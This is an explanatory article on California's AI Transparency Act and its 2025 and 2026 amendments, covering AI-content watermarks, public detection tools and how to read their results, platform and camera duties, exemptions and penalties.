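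These tools show that a provider can build what the 2024 law called an AI detection tool, at least for images and audio, though some may not have met every requirement of that law. For example, the law required a tool to accept web addresses as well as uploads, but OpenAI's announcement and help page mention only uploads.

The tools also differ in what a positive result means. OpenAI tells users that an image with either of its signals came from its tools, and that errors are possible but rare. It adds that the result does not confirm that the image is accurate, unedited or in its proper context. Anthropic's marks indicate only that Claude may have processed the content, since people also use Claude to proofread, translate or convert their own work.

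Anthropic puts watermarks in text but only metadata in image files. Its checker would therefore find nothing in a screenshot of a picture made with Claude, because the screenshot wouldn't carry over the metadata. OpenAI uses both watermarks and metadata on images.

### The risk of opening a tool to everyone

Journalists and voters can check a suspicious picture only if the detection tool is public, but a public tool also exposes the watermark to oracle attacks. The API that the 2024 law required makes it easy to automate thousands of test queries. Gowal and colleagues note that a system is easiest to protect when the provider keeps it internal, and they suggest limiting how many queries the detector answers per second.

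The risk of opening a detection tool to the public depends on the kind of mark it reads. Attackers have little reason to query a tool that reads only signed metadata, because anyone can delete metadata without the tool, and forging a signature takes the provider's private key. Anthropic therefore risks little by opening such a tool. A watermark detector reveals more to attackers, particularly if it shows a numerical score, because they can then see how close an attempt came to succeeding.

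Restricting access to the detection tool can slow some attackers, but it would not stop every attack. One of the Maryland researchers' successful attacks required no access to the detector. Restricting access also takes the tool away from the people it was meant to help. The 2024 law's compromise, a public tool with reasonable security limits, suits image watermarks fairly well. For text, where marks are weaker and false accusations more likely, providers have so far chosen to restrict access.

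### How to read a positive or negative result

Even a good tool can raise many false alarms when the content it looks for is rare. Suppose people submit 10,000 images to a provider's tool, and 100 of them came from the provider's system. Suppose also that the tool finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag 90 images correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about one in ten flags would be a false alarm.

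| | From the provider | Not from the provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool finds a mark | 90 | about 10 | about 100 |
| Tool finds no mark | 10 | about 9,890 | about 9,900 |

About 90% of the positive results are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 images had come from the provider, the tool would have produced 9 correct positives and about 10 false ones, so slightly more than half of its positive results would have been wrong.

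Detection is much less reliable for text. At OpenAI's reported rates, and again with 100 of the provider's passages among 10,000, the tool would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 99 passages from other sources, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct. If users had changed a quarter of the words in each of the provider's passages, the tool would correctly flag only 17 and still wrongly flag 99.

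A negative result is easier to misread. In the image example, only 10 of the roughly 9,900 unflagged pictures came from the provider, so the tool is very good at ruling out the provider's own system. But if 2,000 of the other pictures came from other companies' generators or open-source models, the tool would correctly leave nearly all of them unflagged, and about one in five unflagged pictures would be AI-generated.

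OpenAI's tool therefore draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark. It can miss images that have lost their marks, came from an unsupported source, or were made before the company began adding marks.

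## The 2025 delay, the August 2026 start and the September 2026 rewrite

Newsom signed SB 942 in September 2024, and it was due to start on 1 January 2026. AB 853, a 2025 bill by Buffy Wicks, delayed the start by seven months. Her failed 2024 bill, AB 3211, would have covered AI systems, cameras and online platforms together. AB 853 instead added cameras and platforms to Becker's SB 942, and LegiScan's *CA AB853* lists Becker as a sponsor of the 2025 bill.

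The delay was added late, in Senate amendments of 5 September 2025 that moved the operative date to 2 August 2026, the day the marking rules in the EU's AI Act were due to apply. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025), a staff analysis written three days later, mentions the new date without explaining it. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, says the purpose was to align with the EU. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, adds in *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) that the delay gave companies more time to build the technology.

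### Platforms, model hosts and cameras

The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 853*, left AI providers' duties unchanged and gave new duties to three other groups.

| Who | Which companies | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large online platforms | Social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with over 2,000,000 monthly users | Find provenance data in content and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |
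| GenAI hosting platforms | Sites that offer a GenAI system's source code or model weights for download | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Capture device manufacturers | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Mark recordings by default, and give users a choice | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale from that day |

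A large platform will have to tell users whether a file has provenance data, which AI system or device made or substantially altered it, and whether it has a digital signature. Users must also be able to inspect the full record on the platform, through a link, or by downloading a copy with the data attached. The platform may not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. From January 2027, a large platform that knowingly removes signed metadata on upload, as in the earlier example of the collapsed bridge, will usually break the law.

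These duties cover only provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". C2PA's signed metadata is the obvious candidate. A platform does not have to look for a watermark that only one company's detector can read.

The penalty is the same $5,000 per violation. The sentence that makes each day a separate violation lists covered providers, large online platforms and device makers, but not hosting platforms. A hosting platform that knowingly offers a non-marking model for a month might therefore owe $5,000 rather than $150,000.

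### Support, opposition and the narrowing of AB 853

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, sponsored the bill. Consumer Reports, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action, the Transparency Coalition and Truepic, a company that sells image authentication, also supported it. TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy opposed it.

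The Consumer Technology Association argued that AB 853 would impose requirements before the tools for compliance were "widely available, widely adopted, or even fully developed". The association, which had published its own provenance standard, said that companies need time to converge on standards. This objection is weaker against the amended text. Under that text, platforms would have no provenance data to look for if no specification were widely adopted, and device makers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible.

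The amendments of 5 September made several other concessions to industry:

- Web browsers and advertising networks dropped out of the definition of a large online platform, and only messaging services that can reach more than 100 users at once stayed in.
- The ban on stripping provenance data had been absolute. It now applied only to knowing removal, and only to data in a standard format.
- Device makers no longer had to show an indicator while a device was adding provenance data, or open their secure hardware to other companies' camera apps.
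- A ban on software designed mainly to remove hidden marks disappeared.

The deleted ban matters most for the reliability dispute. The trade associations had objected in 2024 that people could remove watermarks, and the ban was the bill's only measure against companies that sell the means to remove them.

The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 60 votes to 4 on 12 September, and Newsom signed the bill on 13 October. In his signing message, quoted in O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), he acknowledged concerns about "implementation challenges that could lead to unintended consequences". He encouraged the legislature to pass a follow-up bill in 2026 to address "these technical feasibility issues". CCIA (2025) welcomed that acknowledgement, which came a year after the coalition had dropped its opposition to SB 942.

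### The start on 2 August 2026

The 2024 duties took effect for providers on Sunday 2 August 2026. The statute sets that date, although a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), gives it as 1 August. Becker called the start "the beginning of a quiet revolution" and said most people would notice no dramatic change overnight. At a press conference the next day, he compared provenance data to a list of ingredients and said the long lead time was meant to make compliance feasible for companies. Meta and Google did not answer Piedmont Exedra's questions about whether they were complying.

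Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess chaired the working group that wrote the marking and detection rules in the EU's voluntary code. They said in Becker's release that California's law had played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules and that the two sets of rules were aligned.

The dates were less well aligned. On 2 August, the EU's marking duty, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, began to apply only to systems that came onto the market from that day. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a summer amendment gave older systems until 2 December. California had no such grace period, although it had delayed its own law by seven months to wait for the EU. An image generator launched in 2025 with three million monthly users had to mark its output under California law in August, but under EU law only in December.

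Attorney General Rob Bonta, one of the officials who can enforce the Act, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September over a different matter. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of incidents resulting from the operation of OpenAI's models. The department said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

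The trade associations had wanted California to wait for federal standards. Two years later, Becker spoke of an "absence of federal leadership", and David Evan Harris of CITED said Washington was "abdicating responsibility". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes "growing tension" in American AI governance as Newsom considered that September's bills. State laws on synthetic media can also be blocked in court, as happened to two California laws of 2024 on deceptive election content, AB 2655 and AB 2839, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Those cases are only a rough guide to how the AI Transparency Act would fare, because the blocked laws restricted what people could distribute or what platforms could leave up, while the Act requires information about where content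 came from.

### What SB 1000 changed for providers

Becker introduced SB 1000 in February 2026 as the follow-up bill. It was an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote and takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. Its supporters wanted it in force before the August start, but the legislature was still amending it on 21 August. Newsom signed it on 30 September as Chapter 861. By then, the 2024 duties had applied for 59 days.

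The final text, on CalMatters' site, removes the user threshold, so anyone who produces a GenAI system that is publicly accessible in California is now a covered provider. It also limits the entertainment exemption to products that offer only non-user-generated video games. Television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences" are no longer exempt.

The disclosure verification tool does most of what the AI detection tool did, and it must still be free and public. A provider may now comply by directing users to another company's tool, if that tool meets the Act's requirements, can read the provider's marks, and is easy to find in the provider's interface. Several providers could therefore share one tool, though the Act doesn't require it. Sharing would spare people from guessing which company's tool to try.

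SB 1000 also addresses whether a provider may restrict access to its detection tool to stop an oracle attack on its watermark. Providers may now set reasonable limits "to prevent misuse of the tool for malicious purposes", which should cover such attacks. But they may handle users' personal information only as "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act, so a provider that logs IP addresses to stop an attacker must still show that it needs them.

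The tool may now show someone's personal information if they expressly agree after being warned that it can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. Senate staff had in mind people who want credit for their work.

### Which edits count, and what the mark must do

The 2024 law was ambiguous about real photographs retouched with AI. SB 1000 requires a hidden mark on content that the system "created or altered, except by minor modification", and the mark must now show whether the system created the content or altered it. The Act lists the minor modifications: sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, removing noise, converting the file format, and changing brightness, contrast or color.

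A provider need not mark a holiday photograph that someone brightens with its AI editor, but it must mark one if the editor removes a stranger from the background. The list is easy to apply because it names techniques regardless of their effect. That is also a weakness, because cropping can remove the person who explains a scene, and a change of color could turn a red traffic light green. CITED supported the general idea but asked for more specific descriptions of the techniques.

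The 2024 law allowed for feasibility in only some parts of the marking duty. SB 1000 applies the phrase "to the extent it is technically feasible" to the whole duty and drops the words "and reasonable". Providers can now plead infeasibility on any part of the duty, but they can no longer rely on the text to argue that a feasible mark would be unreasonably expensive.

Under SB 1000, the mark must be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". SB 942 already required marks to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", so Becker was not quite right to explain the change by saying that SB 942 had not required consistency with widely adopted standards. But SB 942's wording was looser than AB 853's. Under AB 853, platforms had to read only data in a format that a standards body had adopted, so a provider could have complied with SB 942 by using a mark that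 no platform had to read. SB 1000 narrows that gap with this wording and by redefining provenance data as information in a format that a standards body has adopted.

### When a licensee removes the marks

SB 1000 replaces the 2024 law's 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence with a procedure that gives the licensee a chance to fix the problem:

1. The provider tells each licensee about its obligations when it grants the licence.
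2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorization or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to report which it did.
4. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the licensee did neither, the provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General.

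A provider has up to 72 hours after discovering the problem to send its notice, and the licensee then has four days. The process can therefore take seven days, compared with four under the old rule. The Act sets no deadline for the report to the Attorney General, and providers still have no duty to monitor their licensees.

SB 1000 deletes a separate provision that limited suits against licensees to a court order and legal costs. This appears to leave licensees subject to the general penalty of $5,000 per violation.

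### Assistive technology

Some people with ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI-generated voices. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned that marking this speech as AI-generated would misdescribe words the speaker had chosen and could reveal their disability. It asked for an exemption for audio tools. Becker worried that others would exploit an outright exemption, and at first proposed only that the mark show whether the system was assistive technology.

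As a compromise, the final text exempts GenAI systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" until 1 January 2029. After that, these systems must add marks that identify them as assistive. This deals with the first complaint, because a listener who checks the recording can learn why the voice is synthetic. But it makes the second worse, because the listener can also infer that the speaker probably has a disability.

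A provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. That penalty expires on 1 January 2029, and SB 1000 excludes false claims from the ordinary $5,000 penalty. Unless the legislature acts before then, false claims will remain illegal but carry no civil penalty under the Act.

### Lawsuits over the first 59 days

SB 1000 also bars anyone from maintaining a suit filed before 30 September 2026 if the alleged conduct would not violate the Act as amended. This would end a suit against a provider for offering no visible label in August, but not one for offering no detection tool at all. At $5,000 a day, the penalty for all 59 days without a tool would be $295,000.

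The provision refers only to suits filed before 30 September. Read literally, it does not bar a city attorney from suing in October over a label missing in August, although it would be strange if filing later improved the suit's chance of success.

### The dispute over visible labels

In arguing for the rewrite, Becker conceded part of what the trade associations had said in 2024. He said some marking methods were "still in their nascency" and not yet robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, compression, added noise or changes of file format. SB 1000 addresses these weaknesses mainly through standards and the broader feasibility qualifier. It also requires marks to be extraordinarily difficult to "tamper with" as well as to remove, but it still imposes no penalty on anyone who puts a false mark on a real picture.

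The more contested change ended the duty to offer users a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabeled is authentic. Senate staff added that labels are easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company arguing from the standpoint of criminal investigators, said a label could delay urgent cases. It cited reports that offenders were labeling real child sexual abuse material as AI-generated so that investigators would turn to other files first.

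CITED objected that a visible label remains the quickest way for a consumer to learn where content came from, and that in the vast majority of cases its usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people. It noted that Washington State's legislature had passed a similar law, HB 1170, that keeps visible labels.

ForensicVB's example shows why investigators shouldn't trust labels, but it is a weak reason to repeal this duty. An offender can type "AI-generated" on a file whether or not any provider offers a label, and can also put a hidden mark on a real picture by passing it through a generator. Becker's worry about unlabeled content also applies to hidden marks, because people can misread a tool's empty result in the same way. Still, CITED lost less than it might seem, because the label had been optional for users since June 2024, so anyone who meant to deceive could decline it, and providers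 can still offer one. From January 2027 the large platforms will have to display provenance information themselves, which should reach more people than a label that users had to request.

### Small providers and TechNet's requests

Becker justified covering providers of every size by arguing that current provenance standards cost little compared with developing a model. That comparison fits a hobbyist who downloads an open-source model, modifies it and puts it online less well than a company that trains its own, because someone else paid for the hobbyist's training run. Senate staff wrote that the change was meant to reach such hobbyists. The permission to use third-party tools does help them, because they can add standard metadata and link to an existing checker. But the penalty of $5,000 a day does not depend on size, so it is far more serious for a hobbyist than for Google.

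TechNet, which had led the opposition in 2024, took a "support if amended" position in June 2026. It praised the bill for preferring hidden marks to "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". In 2024 the coalition had aimed its feasibility objections mainly at hidden watermarks and detection.

TechNet asked for three further changes and got part of one. The final text does not exempt systems that providers supply to other businesses. It also keeps the strict limit on personal information, which TechNet said would prevent providers from using operational data to improve their tools. TechNet also objected that the bill made model developers responsible for policing their customers. Providers must still act on violations they know about, but the August amendments let them send a notice instead of cutting a customer off. No organisation had registered opposition when the Assembly passed the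 bill 72 to 0 on 25 August. The Senate approved the final version 40 to 0 two days later.
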